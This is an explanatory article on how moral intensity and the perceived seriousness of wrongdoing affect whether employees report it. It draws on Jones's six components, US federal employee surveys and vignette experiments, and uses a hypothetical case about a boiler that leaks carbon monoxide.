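# Moral intensity and the perceived seriousness of wrongdoing as reasons for reporting it

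## What are moral intensity and perceived seriousness?

In business ethics, moral intensity is the strength of the moral demand that an issue places on a person deciding how to respond to it. The management scholar Thomas Jones introduced the term in 1991 and based it on six features of the issue, such as how much harm there is and how soon it comes. Perceived seriousness is how grave a wrong looks overall to someone who has come across it. Researchers use both concepts to explain why some people who witness wrongdoing at work report it and others keep quiet. The question now also arises in companies that develop artificial intelligence, where employees may learn of dangers that are very large, uncertain and spread across everyone.

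### Whistleblowing as a series of decisions

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives a widely used definition of whistleblowing, as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act on them. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so they need someone else to do it. The definition includes internal auditors whose job is to report wrongdoing and people who report anonymously, but not employees who suggest better ways to run the organisation. The whistleblower must regard the practice as outside what the organisation may properly do, so what counts as wrongdoing is partly a matter of opinion.

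In this literature, an observer is anyone who has witnessed wrongdoing or has direct evidence of it, whether or not they report it. Observers can report to someone inside the organisation (internal reporting) or to an outside body such as a regulator, a legislature or a newspaper (external reporting). Some earlier writers had counted only external reporting as whistleblowing, but Near and Miceli counted both. They argued that a complaint to anyone may threaten the people responsible, because it shows that somebody knows and means to stop them, and that nobody had yet compared internal and external whistleblowers.

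In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a company that makes home gas boilers finds an old test sheet showing that a prototype leaked carbon monoxide. A manager had removed the result from the safety file, and the boiler is now on sale.

In the 1985 model, the engineer faces two decisions. The first is whether what she has found is wrong. People are more likely to think so when the evidence is unambiguous and when the conduct conflicts with their own values or the organisation's professed standards. The engineer may have doubts, because perhaps the firm fixed the leak and repeated the test, and the sheet is left over from the first test.

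If an observer decides that an act is wrong, she then has to decide whether to report it. In Near and Miceli's account, seriousness affects this second decision in two ways. Other people will also think a serious wrong worth correcting, so the observer has more reason to expect that a report will work. And she may think the wrong important enough to put up with retaliation. Near and Miceli expected few external complaints about minor matters, because an observer who complains outside the organization needs public support and may not get it for something trivial.

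The engineer may also ask whether any of this is her responsibility. The 1985 model has no separate step for that question, although it distinguishes people whose role requires them to report from people who feel only generally accountable for what their organisation does. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021), a later review of 217 studies of people's intentions to report, found enough work on responsibility to make it a separate theme, covering personal responsibility, the responsibilities of a role, and the habit of shifting responsibility onto others. An engineer who signed the boiler's safety file is in a different position from one who found the sheet by chance.

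The observer also needs to know where to take a complaint, to believe that it would change something, and to see no easier way of getting the same result. Near and Miceli suspected that observers consider whether a report would be effective before they think about punishment, because someone who expects it to achieve nothing has no reason to work out how it might harm her. They cited a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80 per cent of respondents put effectiveness among their two most important motives, compared with about 40 per cent for protection from retaliation. Finally, the observer considers the potential harm to herself, which depends partly on whether she could find another job and who would support her.

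The organisation then decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the person who complained. The sequence can also start again. If the engineer tells the head of safety and nothing happens, she may go through the same considerations when deciding whether to tell the regulator.

Seriousness is therefore one of several considerations in this model, and someone who thinks a wrong is grave may still not report it for other reasons. The engineer may think the leak is appalling but say nothing because she believes the regulator never acts.

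### Jones's complaint and the six components

Jones criticised a group of models, mostly from the 1980s, of how people in business make ethical decisions. These models explained choices by differences between people, such as how far their moral reasoning had developed, and between organisations, such as their codes of conduct and rewards. They took little account of what the choice was about. In *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, Moores, Smith and Limayem (2018) restate Jones's complaint that none of the models distinguished a trivial act, such as taking office supplies home, from an egregious one, such as releasing a dangerous product. For the same employee in the same firm, the models would predict the same behaviour in both cases.

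Jones was not quite the first to look at the issue itself. Near and Miceli had already included seriousness in their model, though as a single item. Morris and McDonald (2013), in *The Role of Moral Intensity in Moral Judgments*, first published in 1995, also point to a 1989 paper by Denis Collins, who tied condemnation of a wrongful act to its intentionality, visibility, severity, repetition, permanency and verifiability. Jones chose a different set of six components for moral intensity, which he defined as "the extent of issue-related moral imperative in a situation", and briefly illustrated each one.

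Magnitude of consequences is the total harm an act does to its victims, or the total benefit to its beneficiaries. An act that injures 1,000 people has greater magnitude than one that injures 10 in the same way. Social consensus is the degree to which people agree that an act is wrong or right. Jones thought there was more agreement in Texas than in Mexico that bribing a customs official is wrong. Probability of effect is the chance that the act takes place and causes the predicted harm. It is higher for selling a gun to a known armed robber than for selling one to a law-abiding citizen.

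Temporal immediacy is how soon the consequences follow. It is greater for a drug that gives 1 per cent of its users a nervous reaction soon after they take it than for one that gives 1 per cent a nervous disorder after 20 years. Proximity is how near the decision maker feels to the victims, socially, culturally, psychologically or physically. Layoffs in one's own unit are closer than layoffs at a remote plant. Concentration of effect is how few people bear a harm of a given total size. In Jones's example, a change in warranty policy that denies 10 people claims of $10,000 each has a more concentrated effect than one that denies 10,000 people claims of $10 each, although both total $100,000.

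The boiler case can be altered in the same way, one component at a time, with everything else held fixed.

| Component | Lower intensity | Higher intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | A leak gives the household headaches | A leak kills the household |
| Social consensus | The test was voluntary and many firms skip it | The law requires the test and the whole trade would call hiding it fraud |
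| Probability of effect | The seal cracks in one boiler in 50,000 | The seal cracks in one boiler in 50 |
| Temporal immediacy | The seal lasts 15 years before it cracks | The seal cracks in the first winter |
| Proximity | The firm exports the boiler to a country the engineer has never visited | The firm sells the boiler in the engineer's own town |
| Concentration of effect | 100,000 owners pay £10 each for repairs | 100 owners pay £10,000 each for repairs |

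The last row uses repair bills instead of poisoning because the same total amount of money can be divided among many people or few. A death can only be spread as risk, with many people each facing a small chance of dying instead of a few facing a large one. That changes each person's chance of harm as well as the number of people exposed.

Applying these components to whistleblowing is complicated because it involves two acts, the manager's act of hiding the test and the engineer's act of reporting it. Her colleagues may agree completely that the manager did wrong but disagree about whether she should go to a newspaper, so social consensus can be high about the hiding and low about the reporting. Most of the components describe the original wrong. Whether a report would prevent the harm is a separate question, which falls under effectiveness in Near and Miceli's sense.

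### How the components combine

Jones used expected value for part of the answer. He defined the expected consequences of an act as the magnitude of the harm, multiplied by the chance that the act takes place and the chance that it then causes the harm. Suppose the boiler is not yet on sale and its launch has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead. If 10,000 homes are due to get one and one seal in 50 cracks, the expected number of homes with a leak is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 100.

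Immediacy, proximity and concentration do not appear in that product. Someone who cared only about expected harm would ignore them, except to allow for the difficulty of predicting the distant future. Jones included them because he wanted to model how people actually decide. He borrowed the idea of proportion from moral philosophy and criminal law, where responsibility and punishment increase with the seriousness of the offence, but in his model the issues people feel most strongly about need not be the most harmful.

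In Jones's model, the six components together determine how intense an issue is, and an increase in any of them should raise the total if the others stay the same. Morris and McDonald note that Jones did not specify how to measure the combined effect. In a 1992 follow-up, Jones and Vandra Huber assumed that each component acts independently.

The gap matters most for issues that score high on one component and low on another. Suppose someone rates two issues from 1 to 10, giving the first 10 for magnitude and 1 for probability, and the second 5 for each. Adding the scores puts the first issue slightly ahead, 11 to 10, but multiplying them puts it far behind, 10 to 25. Neither Jones's theory nor a study that varies one component at a time can settle how serious observers would judge such issues to be.

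Researchers also disagree about whether to score the components separately. Moores and colleagues argue that most researchers have misread Jones, who defined one construct with six parts, by testing each part on its own. They built a single score from six questionnaire items and found that splitting it into several factors made no significant difference to their results. They take this as confirmation that moral intensity is one coherent construct, but that conclusion seems stronger than the finding supports. A combined score can predict judgments well even if one or two components account for nearly all of its predictive power. There is some reason to think they do, since Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, found consistent support across 125 empirical papers only for magnitude of consequences and social consensus.

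### Rest's four stages

Jones linked his components to a model that the psychologist James Rest published in 1986. Rest divided moral behaviour into four parts, which later writers usually label recognition, judgment, intention and behaviour. A person notices that a situation raises a moral issue and sees how it could hurt someone, judges which course of action is most justifiable, commits to it, and carries it out, persisting if it gets difficult. The engineer has to see the missing test result as more than a filing error, conclude that she ought to tell somebody, and decide to do it. Then she has to send the email and stand by it when her manager asks her to take it back.

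Jones expected intensity to matter at all four stages. Large, close and concentrated harms are vivid, so people notice them. Moral reasoning takes effort, and people put in more when more is at stake. They also hold themselves and others more responsible for grave outcomes, which strengthens their intention to act. Jones predicted that people would act on their intentions more often when intensity is high. He thought that the organisation also influences the last two stages, intention and behaviour, so pressure from an employer could counteract the effect of the issue's gravity.

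The stages don't always run in order. Moores and colleagues describe feedback between them, so that a failure to act may come from refusing to recognise the issue or from playing it down. An engineer who is frightened of losing her job may persuade herself that the test never mattered. If she does, she will rate the problem as minor when asked, but that rating will not be the cause of her silence. In Moores and colleagues' own test, recognition had no significant effect once they accounted for moral intensity, which had a strong effect on judgment. People may respond directly to how bad an issue is, without first classifying it as moral.

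A reporting intention is what people say they would do about a wrong, which can differ from what they actually do. This gap is a problem for research because intentions are much easier to study than behaviour. Researchers usually measure intentions with a vignette study, in which people read a short invented case and say how they would respond. Of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, 117 measured intentions in a hypothetical case, and only 30 dealt with intentions during real past events.

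### Four things that studies confuse

"Moral intensity" and "seriousness" can mean the actual features of an issue, how an observer perceives those features, a single overall rating, or the strength of a person's own morals. A finding about one of these may not hold for another.

Jones meant the actual features of an issue. If the seal cracks in one boiler in 50, the probability of the effect is one in 50, whatever the engineer believes. Morris and McDonald objected that people act on what they perceive. They gave 182 management students three short cases and varied two components of moral intensity in each. In one, a bicycle company considered paying a bribe to enter a foreign market or to win a domestic contract. The bribe was either $100,000 for a profit of $1 million or $800,000 for a profit of $8 million. In another, a factory considered dumping solvents down a storm drain, either nearby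 or far away, with harm either at once or decades later. In the third, a bookshop promised a student or a state agency a delivery date that it had a 30 or a 75 per cent chance of meeting. The students then rated each component themselves.

Their ratings often did not match what the researchers had written into the cases. That supports the objection, although the cases themselves may explain some of the mismatch. In the bribery case, "greater consequences" meant a bigger bribe and a bigger profit for the company, and a reader could reasonably see no more harm in the second version than in the first. The bookshop case is not very serious in either version.

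Many later studies measure only perceptions. Blais and Thompson (2008), in *Decision processes in military moral dilemmas*, asked 64 people to consider two cases, one about disciplining a disobedient officer and one about letting refugees into a military camp. The participants rated the magnitude, probability and social acceptability of each possible response's consequences, and these ratings predicted which response they judged more moral. Neither case produced a clear majority for one response. The result is evidence of how a person's perceptions relate to one another, but much weaker evidence about whether changing the facts would change anyone's judgment. The same people supplied both sets of ratings in the same sitting, and someone who already favours a response may rate its consequences more favourably.

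A single rating of seriousness is cruder than measuring Jones's six components separately. If a researcher asks the engineer to rate the wrongdoing from 1 to 7 and she answers 6, she may be thinking of the number of homes, the broken law, or the manager's lie to her, which is not one of the six components. *Moral Intensity, Issue Importance, and Ethical Reasoning in Operations Situations* (2012) treats the perceived importance of an issue as a separate variable, which the components may influence to different degrees. Other writers merge importance with the components. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, for instance, describes Jones's intensity simply as severity. A single rating is short enough for a large workplace survey and may capture something the six components miss, but it doesn't show which feature of the wrongdoing mattered to the person.

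The strength of a person's own morals is different from the moral intensity of an issue, and confusing the two can seriously mislead readers. Nicholls and colleagues define moral intensity as "the strength of a person's morals". They list it as a personal factor, beside moral courage and moral identity, and place the severity of the wrongdoing among the characteristics of the offence. This is close to the reverse of what Jones intended, since he proposed the term to get away from explanations based on character. Nicholls and colleagues count seven studies of moral intensity, six of which found a positive relationship with whistleblowing, but the count alone does not show whether graver issues or people with stricter morals produced it.

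Two engineers can find the same test sheet, believe the same things about the seal and both rate the matter 6 out of 7. If only one reports it, because she cannot stand dishonesty, the difference is in the engineers, and no measure of the issue will show it.

Research linking these measures to reporting repeatedly uses two statistics, correlations and odds ratios. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The odds of reporting are the number of people who report divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. If 20 out of 100 observers report a minor wrong and 50 out of 100 report a grave one, the odds are 0.25 and 1, and the odds ratio is 4, although the share who report is only 2.5 times as large.

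## Are graver wrongs reported more often in real workplaces?

On some measures, US federal employees who came across a serious wrong have reported it about twice as often as those who came across a minor one. In a 1992 survey, 78 per cent of people who saw someone tolerate a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw someone steal government property. It is harder to tell whether observers report a wrong because they think it is serious, since nearly all the evidence comes from people looking back on their decisions.

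In most field surveys of whistleblowing, researchers ask a large sample of employees whether they have personally seen wrongdoing in the past year. Employees who say yes then describe one case and what they did about it. The researchers compare those who reported the wrongdoing with those who kept quiet. This excludes everyone who saw nothing, so a survey with 40,000 respondents can leave only about 3,000 people to compare.

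### The federal employee surveys

The longest series of such surveys began with the US Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981). The Board, a federal agency created under a 1978 law, protects the civil service from abuses such as reprisals for whistleblowing. In December 1980 it sent questionnaires to the homes of about 13,000 randomly chosen employees in 15 departments and agencies, and about 8,600 replied. The questionnaire listed ten kinds of wrongdoing, from bribery and theft to waste and dangers to the public, and 45 per cent of respondents said they had seen at least one of them in the past year. Those who had then answered further questions about one case, either the most serious or the one that had affected them most.

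About 70 per cent of the observers had not reported what they saw to anyone. Of those who had, 28 per cent reported it as a routine part of their job, as an auditor would. When the Board excluded these people and anyone who had told only a co-worker, fewer than one in five observers had gone to a responsible official on their own initiative. Many of the wrongs were substantial. Just over half of the observers thought more than $1,000 was involved, and a fifth thought more than $100,000 was.

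The Merit Systems Protection Board asked similar questions in 1983, this time across the whole executive branch, and 4,897 people replied. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) again found that 70 per cent of observers had not reported the wrongdoing. But in the 1992 survey, which had 13,432 respondents, half of the observers had reported it to someone other than a friend, relative or co-worker, according to the Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993).

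Graver wrongs do not seem to explain that rise. Reporting went up by 20 percentage points, while the share of observers who put the cost at $1,000 or more went from 46 per cent in 1983 to 44 per cent in 1992, so factors other than seriousness can clearly make a large difference. The Board thought it more likely that a 1989 law protecting whistleblowers had encouraged people, along with agency programmes that invited staff to point out problems.

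The 1992 survey is the most useful in the series for this question because the Board published a reporting rate for each type of wrong. The table lists those rates next to the share of observers who picked each type as the most serious wrong they had seen. The shares come from the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011).

| Most serious wrong seen, 1992 | Share of observers who picked it | Share of those who reported it |
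|---|---|---|
| Danger to public health or safety | 4.8% | 78% |
| Bribes or kickbacks | 0.2% | 78% |
| Other serious violation of law or regulation | 13.0% | 59% |
| Ineligible people receiving funds, goods or services | 5.0% | 56% |
| Stealing federal funds | 1.9% | 53% |
| Badly managed programme | 35.3% | 52% |
| Unfair advantage to a contractor | 3.9% | 46% |
| Unnecessary or deficient goods or services | 17.9% | 41% |
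| Stealing federal property | 6.3% | 37% |
| Using an official position for personal benefit | 11.9% | 35% |

The figure for bribery means little, since 0.2 per cent of roughly 2,400 observers is about five people. The figure for dangers to the public is more reliable because it comes from about 115 observers. Treating them as a simple random sample gives a likely reporting rate of 70 to 86 per cent, well above the average of 50. The odds of reporting were about six times as high for these dangers as for theft of government property.

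Even so, some people did not report dangers to the public. In the same survey, 96 per cent of all respondents told the Board that a threat to people's lives would be a very important reason to report, but about 22 per cent of those who had seen a danger to public health or safety had not reported it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different groups of people and a danger to health need not threaten anyone's life.

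Reporting is less closely related to the amount of money involved. The Board found that observers of theft of property and misuse of an official position, the two types with the lowest reporting rates, reported more often when they thought the cost was higher, but it did not give the size of that relationship. In the 1980 survey, the thefts of property that employees described most often involved less than $100, which may partly explain the low reporting rate for theft.

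Badly managed programmes are a difficult case for the idea that people report graver wrongs more often. Of the people who picked one, 31 per cent put the cost above $100,000, compared with 8 per cent of those who picked another type of wrongdoing. Yet people reported badly managed programmes only slightly more often, at 52 per cent against an average of about 48 per cent for the other nine types.

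The Board pointed out that a theft or a bribe is a fairly definite event, whereas two people can watch the same programme and disagree about whether anyone is wasting money. Some respondents gave the hiring of women and minorities under equal opportunity policies as their example of waste. Of the observers who saw badly managed programmes, 70 per cent were looking at something outside their own workgroup, compared with 56 per cent for other wrongs. In Jones's terms, these cases often combined a large magnitude of consequences with low social consensus, and an observer who thinks a loss is enormous may still doubt that anyone else would call it wrong.

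In 1992, about 6 per cent of observers who stayed silent said that the wrong was too small to bother with, while 59 per cent said that nothing would be done. Employees answer quite differently when they imagine a case. In 2010 the Board asked respondents to suppose that they saw wrongdoing the next day, and 58 per cent said that worrying it might not be serious enough would affect their decision to some or a great extent.

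These two results are compatible. People who answer about a real case have already decided that what they saw was illegal or wasteful, and have usually picked the worst example they know. They have probably forgotten minor cases or never considered them wrongdoing. Seriousness may therefore have much of its effect at the first decision in Near and Miceli's model, when people decide whether something is wrong. A survey that includes only people who have already decided that it is will not measure that effect.

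### Doubts, loyalty and concern for others

The Board's 2010 survey was the largest of the series. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) used it to compare many possible influences on reporting at once. The Board invited 71,970 federal employees, and 42,020 replied. Of these, 3,770 said they had personally observed wrongdoing or obtained direct evidence of it in the past year.

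Dungan and colleagues counted 1,764 of the observers as whistleblowers because they had told a supervisor, an inspector general, a law enforcement official, a union, a journalist or someone else who might be able to act. Another 1,312 had told nobody. The researchers excluded 601 people who had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or an unspecified "other", and 93 who did not answer the question. Of the rest, 57 per cent had reported. The figure would be 47 per cent if all 3,770 observers were included, so reporting rates from different studies are comparable only if the researchers treated these excluded cases alike.

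Waste made up 60 per cent of the cases these employees had seen. Only 4 per cent had seen someone tolerate a danger to public health or safety. Thirty-five per cent of the cases had cost more than $100,000, and nearly half happened frequently. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about small and large losses of public money, but much less about threats to life.

Dungan and colleagues began with 147 survey questions that might predict reporting and dropped 35 that too many people had skipped. They reduced the rest to 14 factors using factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. They found the groups in the answers of 34,463 employees who had seen no wrongdoing, then checked that the same groups fitted the answers of those who had seen some.

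None of the 14 factors is a rating of how serious the observed wrong was. The closest, which the researchers called "doubts about the act", is an average of three ratings. Employees imagined coming across wrongdoing tomorrow and rated how much each of these worries would affect their decision, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent): that it might not be serious enough; that it might not amount to fraud, waste, abuse, unlawful behaviour or a danger; and that they might not have enough proof.

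Observers with more doubts were less likely to have reported. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of having reported by 0.83, with the other 13 factors held constant. In a group where 57 per cent report, one more point of doubt would lower the share to about 53 per cent, and a rise from 1 to 4 would lower it to about 44 per cent.

The factor mixes doubt about seriousness with doubt about proof, though this result is often taken as evidence about seriousness. The engineer with the boiler test sheet may be sure that a leak would kill someone and worry only that one old sheet proves nothing. A clerk with a complete set of receipts for a colleague's private lunches could have the same score because she worries only that the matter is trivial. The questions also concern an imaginary wrong, so the score may reflect a person's general caution rather than her view of the actual case.

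In a further analysis, Dungan and colleagues significantly improved their predictions by adding how often the observed wrong happened and how much it cost. They noted that more frequent wrongdoing seemed to go with more reporting. This is better evidence for an effect of the issue itself, although both measures are still the observer's own estimates.

Concern for others had the largest association with reporting. This factor covers agreement with statements such as that making a difference in society matters more than personal achievement, and that the respondent would stand up for other people's rights even at the risk of ridicule. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.32, which would raise a group's reporting rate from 57 to about 64 per cent. Loyalty, measured by how much people said they would worry about getting someone in trouble, damaging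 the agency's reputation or seeming disloyal, lowered the odds, multiplying them by 0.88 for each point. When the researchers allowed for the frequency and cost of the wrong, the effect of loyalty became marginal, but that of concern for others remained significant.

Both factors describe the observer rather than the issue, but they may still be related to perceived seriousness. In *Public Service Motivation and Decisions to Report Wrongdoing in U.S. Federal Agencies*, Caillier examined whether seriousness explains the link between commitment to public service and reporting. Committed employees might report more because the same wrong looks worse to them. If so, their ratings of seriousness would partly reflect their own commitment.

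The Board had also asked people how likely they would be to report six kinds of wrongdoer, from a co-worker to a political appointee, so Dungan and colleagues could compare what observers said they would do with what they had done. Concern for others and loyalty predicted both. Fear of reprisal and the importance people attached to bonuses, promotion and other job benefits predicted the hypothetical answers, but with the other factors held constant, neither was significantly related to actual reporting. A 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran had also found that the predictors of intentions do not always predict actions.

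Doubts about the act showed the reverse pattern. They were clearly related to what observers had done, but not significantly related to what observers said they would do. This may be because the hypothetical question specified who the wrongdoer was but not how serious the wrong was or how strong the evidence was, which gave observers little to doubt.

The survey also partially tests Near and Miceli's expectation that people would seldom take minor matters outside the organisation. Of the 1,764 whistleblowers, 359 had used an external channel, and 272 of those had also reported internally. Doubts about the act were unrelated to the choice of channel (odds ratio 1.01). This counts only weakly against the expectation, because a general tendency to doubt is a very indirect measure of how serious the wrongdoing was. People who thought their organisation fair, and people whose agency had taught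 them their rights and how to disclose wrongdoing, tended to report only internally.

### Harm to the observer, and the problem of safety reports

Australian researchers have come closer to measuring seriousness itself. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) describes a survey in which 7,663 officials from 118 federal and state agencies answered questions about their experience of wrongdoing. The survey listed 38 kinds of misconduct in seven categories. When the researchers studied public-interest whistleblowing, they excluded one category, personnel and workplace grievances such as bullying and unfair dismissal.

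They also separated people who reported because of their position from everyone else. Brown defines a "role reporter" as a manager who reported only people below her, or someone who learned of the wrong only because another person had officially reported it to her. This distinction matters when comparing reporting rates by gravity, because senior staff and auditors may come across larger wrongs than other employees do, and their jobs require them to pass these on. In the 1980 federal survey, the Board found that 39 per cent of observers in the Senior Executive Service had reported, compared with about 25 per cent of those in the lowest eight grades. If managers also see the costliest cases, those cases will have a higher reporting rate even if cost influences no one's decision.

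Peter Cassematis and Richard Wortley, who both worked on the project, later compared Australian public employees who had reported wrongdoing with observers who had not. In their 2013 study, the two strongest predictors of reporting were how serious observers thought the wrong was and whether it had harmed them personally. This is the most direct evidence from real workplaces that perceived seriousness matters.

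The seriousness of a wrong and its effect on the observer are hard to separate as predictors, however. A person who has lost a promotion to her manager's nephew will probably think favouritism is a serious matter, and she has a private reason to complain as well as a public one. The design of the 1980 federal survey had the same problem, since observers could pick either the most serious wrong they knew of or the one that had affected them most.

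In a survey of employees at a large military base, published in 2004 by Janet Near and colleagues, people who had seen safety problems were less likely to report them than people who had seen mismanagement or sexual harassment. This doesn't fit the 1992 table of federal employees, where safety problems came near the top, as they should if danger to life mattered most. Personal harm may also help to explain the difference.

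The wording may be one reason. The federal category was a danger to *public* health or safety that someone was tolerating, which suggests a fairly grave situation that somebody already knew about. "Safety problems" on a military base could include a missing guard rail or a blocked fire exit. Sexual harassment has an identifiable victim, who may be the observer herself. We can't tell how bad a wrong was from its type alone, and a ranking by type can reflect who suffered and how clear the evidence was, as well as the size of the harm.

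How often a type of wrong is reported can also depend on who commits it. In the Board's 1992 survey, 92 per cent of employees said they would be likely to report a contractor or vendor, but only 69 per cent said the same of their own supervisor. A wrong that contractors usually commit would therefore tend to be reported more often than one that supervisors usually commit, even if the two did equal damage.

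In 2011, Mark Somers and Jose Casal again studied how the type of wrongdoing affects reporting. Dungan and colleagues cite their study and one by Cassematis and Wortley as earlier work that found situational variables, such as perceived severity and the threat of retaliation, had a large influence on whistleblowing. The results from the military base are a reason not to treat type as a substitute for severity. Ideally, a study would measure both for the same case.

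### Which came first, the rating or the report?

Asking people only about the most serious wrong they have seen removes most of the minor cases. Seriousness then varies less, so any real effect it has on reporting will look smaller than it is. The question may also exaggerate the effect. Someone who saw three wrongs and reported one is likely to remember that one best and may pick it as the worst, which would make serious wrongs seem to be reported more often than they are. The published figures do not show which distortion is larger.

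Surveys of individuals also measure how often witnesses report, which can differ from how often wrongs come to light. In the 1980 survey, the Board found that at least 18 per cent of silent observers kept quiet because somebody else had already reported the wrong, and in 1992 the figure was 12 per cent. Suppose ten people notice the same gas leak and one of them reports it, while ten others each notice a different petty theft and two of them report. The reporting rate is 10 per cent for the leak and 20 per cent for the thefts, yet the leak has come to light and eight of the ten thefts have not. If grave wrongs tend to have more witnesses, the share of witnesses who report will understate how often someone reports them.

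A more basic difficulty is that reporting a wrong can change how serious it seems. Imagine that 100 engineers each find a test sheet like the one for the boiler, and all of them rate the problem 4 out of 7. Fifty report it for reasons unrelated to its seriousness, such as having a sympathetic manager or being about to retire. A year later, a researcher asks all 100 how serious the problem was. The 50 who reported it have argued their case many times and may have lost friends over it, and they now say 5. The 50 who kept quiet would rather not believe that they ignored something dangerous, and they say 3. The researcher will find a strong relationship between seriousness and reporting, even though seriousness did not cause any of the reports.

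The ratings could also diverge without any self-justification. If an engineer's report sets off an investigation that finds leaks in other boilers, she would have good reason to think the problem worse than she first did, while her colleague who stayed silent never learns about those leaks.

Dungan and colleagues recognised a similar problem in their own results, since people who had reported might describe themselves as more concerned for others to justify what they had done. They therefore ran a second study with 150 American workers, who answered one question on each of the 14 factors before they knew that whistleblowing would come up. Concern for others and loyalty were again the strongest predictors, and no other factor was significant. This design avoided the problem of hindsight, but it measured what people said they would do about an imagined wrong rather than real behaviour. Doubts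 about the act did not predict the answers, though a sample of 150 could easily miss a small effect.

The type of wrong is harder to revise in this way than a rating from 1 to 7. An employee can persuade herself that a stolen laptop was more serious than she first thought, but she will not remember it as a danger to public health. The gap between 78 and 37 per cent in the 1992 survey is therefore better evidence that gravity itself matters than a correlation between two answers from the same person, even though the types differ in more than gravity. Estimates of cost fall in between, because they refer to a fact but leave plenty of room for guesswork. In 1992, 31 per cent of observers told the Board that they did not know what the wrong had cost.

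A researcher could do better by having independent investigators rate each case without knowing who had reported it, or by asking witnesses to rate it before they decide what to do. Asking witnesses beforehand is nearly impossible in a workplace, because nobody knows in advance who will witness a fraud. In an experiment, the researcher can set how serious the wrong is and then see who reports it.

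## Does a more serious wrong make people report, or only say that they would?

People who read about a serious wrong are more likely to say they would report it than people who read about a milder version of the same wrong. Researchers assign the versions at random, so this is good evidence that seriousness changes what people say. There is less evidence about what people actually do, and it is less encouraging. In one laboratory study, 77 per cent of students complied with an unethical request, although only 4 per cent of a separate group who imagined the situation thought they would.

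Researchers often settle for studying intentions because real whistleblowers are hard to find. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, mentions two researchers who took four years to identify and contact 127 whistleblowers. Nicholls and colleagues say that few people ever blow the whistle, and regard intention as the closest precursor to the act.

### An experiment with flour dust

A vignette experiment about the boiler would give everyone the same page about an engineer, an old test sheet and a manager who removed a result from the safety file, except that the leak gives a household headaches in half of the copies and kills them in the other half. The researcher hands out the copies at random and asks each reader how likely she would be to tell the regulator. Brave people, cynical people and people who dislike their own managers are equally likely to get either version, so with enough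 readers these differences roughly cancel out. Nobody has a past decision to justify, because nobody has reported anything yet. If readers of the lethal version give higher answers, and the gap is too big to be explained by chance, then the change in the text caused it.

In *Consequence Seriousness, Gender, and Intentions to Blow the Whistle*, Wise, Barnett and Brown (1997) ran an experiment of this kind with 128 business students at two universities in the southern United States. The students averaged about 25 years old, and nearly three-quarters had jobs. They read about Franklin, a foreman at a company called Master Millers, which has developed a new way of milling wheat flour. The process gives off more dust than the company's emission equipment can handle, and no better equipment will be available for at least two years. If the company waits that long, a competitor may get to market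 first. The general manager therefore runs the process only on Franklin's shift, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., when nobody will detect the extra dust.

In the mild version, the dust has been linked to minor irritation of the throat and lungs and poses little long-term risk. In the serious version, it has been linked to serious lung disease and is a long-term threat to the employees and the surrounding community. The two versions were otherwise identical. Answering as Franklin, each student gave four ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, of how likely they would be to notify the appropriate authorities.

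Average willingness to report was 5.84 among the 64 students who read the mild version and 6.63 among the 64 who read the serious one. If seriousness made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about three times in 100. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. If someone picked one student at random from each group, the one who had read the serious version would be more willing to report about 60 per cent of the time.

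That is a moderate effect. The students' sex made about twice as much difference, with women averaging 6.89 and men 5.36. Women who had read about minor irritation were more willing to report (6.52) than men who had read about serious lung disease (5.82). But seriousness raised women's and men's answers by similar amounts, as Jones would have predicted for an effect of the issue itself.

One reason the gap isn't larger may be that even the mild version is fairly bad. In both, a manager hides pollution by running a process at night, so a student who objects to the concealment has a reason to report it whether the dust is dangerous or merely irritating. The experiment measured how much difference lung disease makes when there is already a deception to report. Comparing a trivial breach of the rules with a fatal one would probably show a wider gap, so there is no single figure for the effect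 of seriousness.

The scores also cannot be converted into reporting rates. A rise from 5.84 to 6.63 might lead many more people to report, or hardly any, depending on how sure of themselves people have to be before they act.

### When the readers supply the ratings

In many studies, everyone reads the same case and rates how serious the conduct is, and the researchers check whether people who give higher ratings are also more willing to report it. Schultz, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *An Investigation of the Reporting of Questionable Acts in an International Setting*, did this with managers and professional staff in three countries. Participants read six cases. For each one, they rated how serious the act was, how responsible they were for reporting it and how bad the consequences of reporting it would be for them, and then said how likely they were to report it.

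The results were mixed, according to Ayers and Kaplan's *Wrongdoing by Consultants* (2005). Seriousness was significantly related to intentions to report when Schultz and colleagues pooled the three countries, but not among the Americans alone. The American sample was smaller than the pooled one, which makes a real relationship easier to miss, so this is not strong evidence that seriousness was unrelated to the Americans' intentions.

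Ayers and Kaplan used the same three ratings in their own study of 74 graduate students. They asked the students to imagine working for a clothing retailer that has hired consultants to install new software. Late one night, the employee overhears two consultants talking. In one version, they plan to hide the cost of redoing six months of botched work in their future bills. In the other, they plan to bring in inexperienced staff and keep charging for experienced staff. Either plan would cost the retailer $300,000, and nobody else overhears them.

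Students who rated the wrong one point more serious, on a scale from 1 to 7, were on average 0.26 points more willing to tell management and 0.39 points more willing to use an anonymous hotline. Both estimates control for the students' ratings of responsibility and personal cost.

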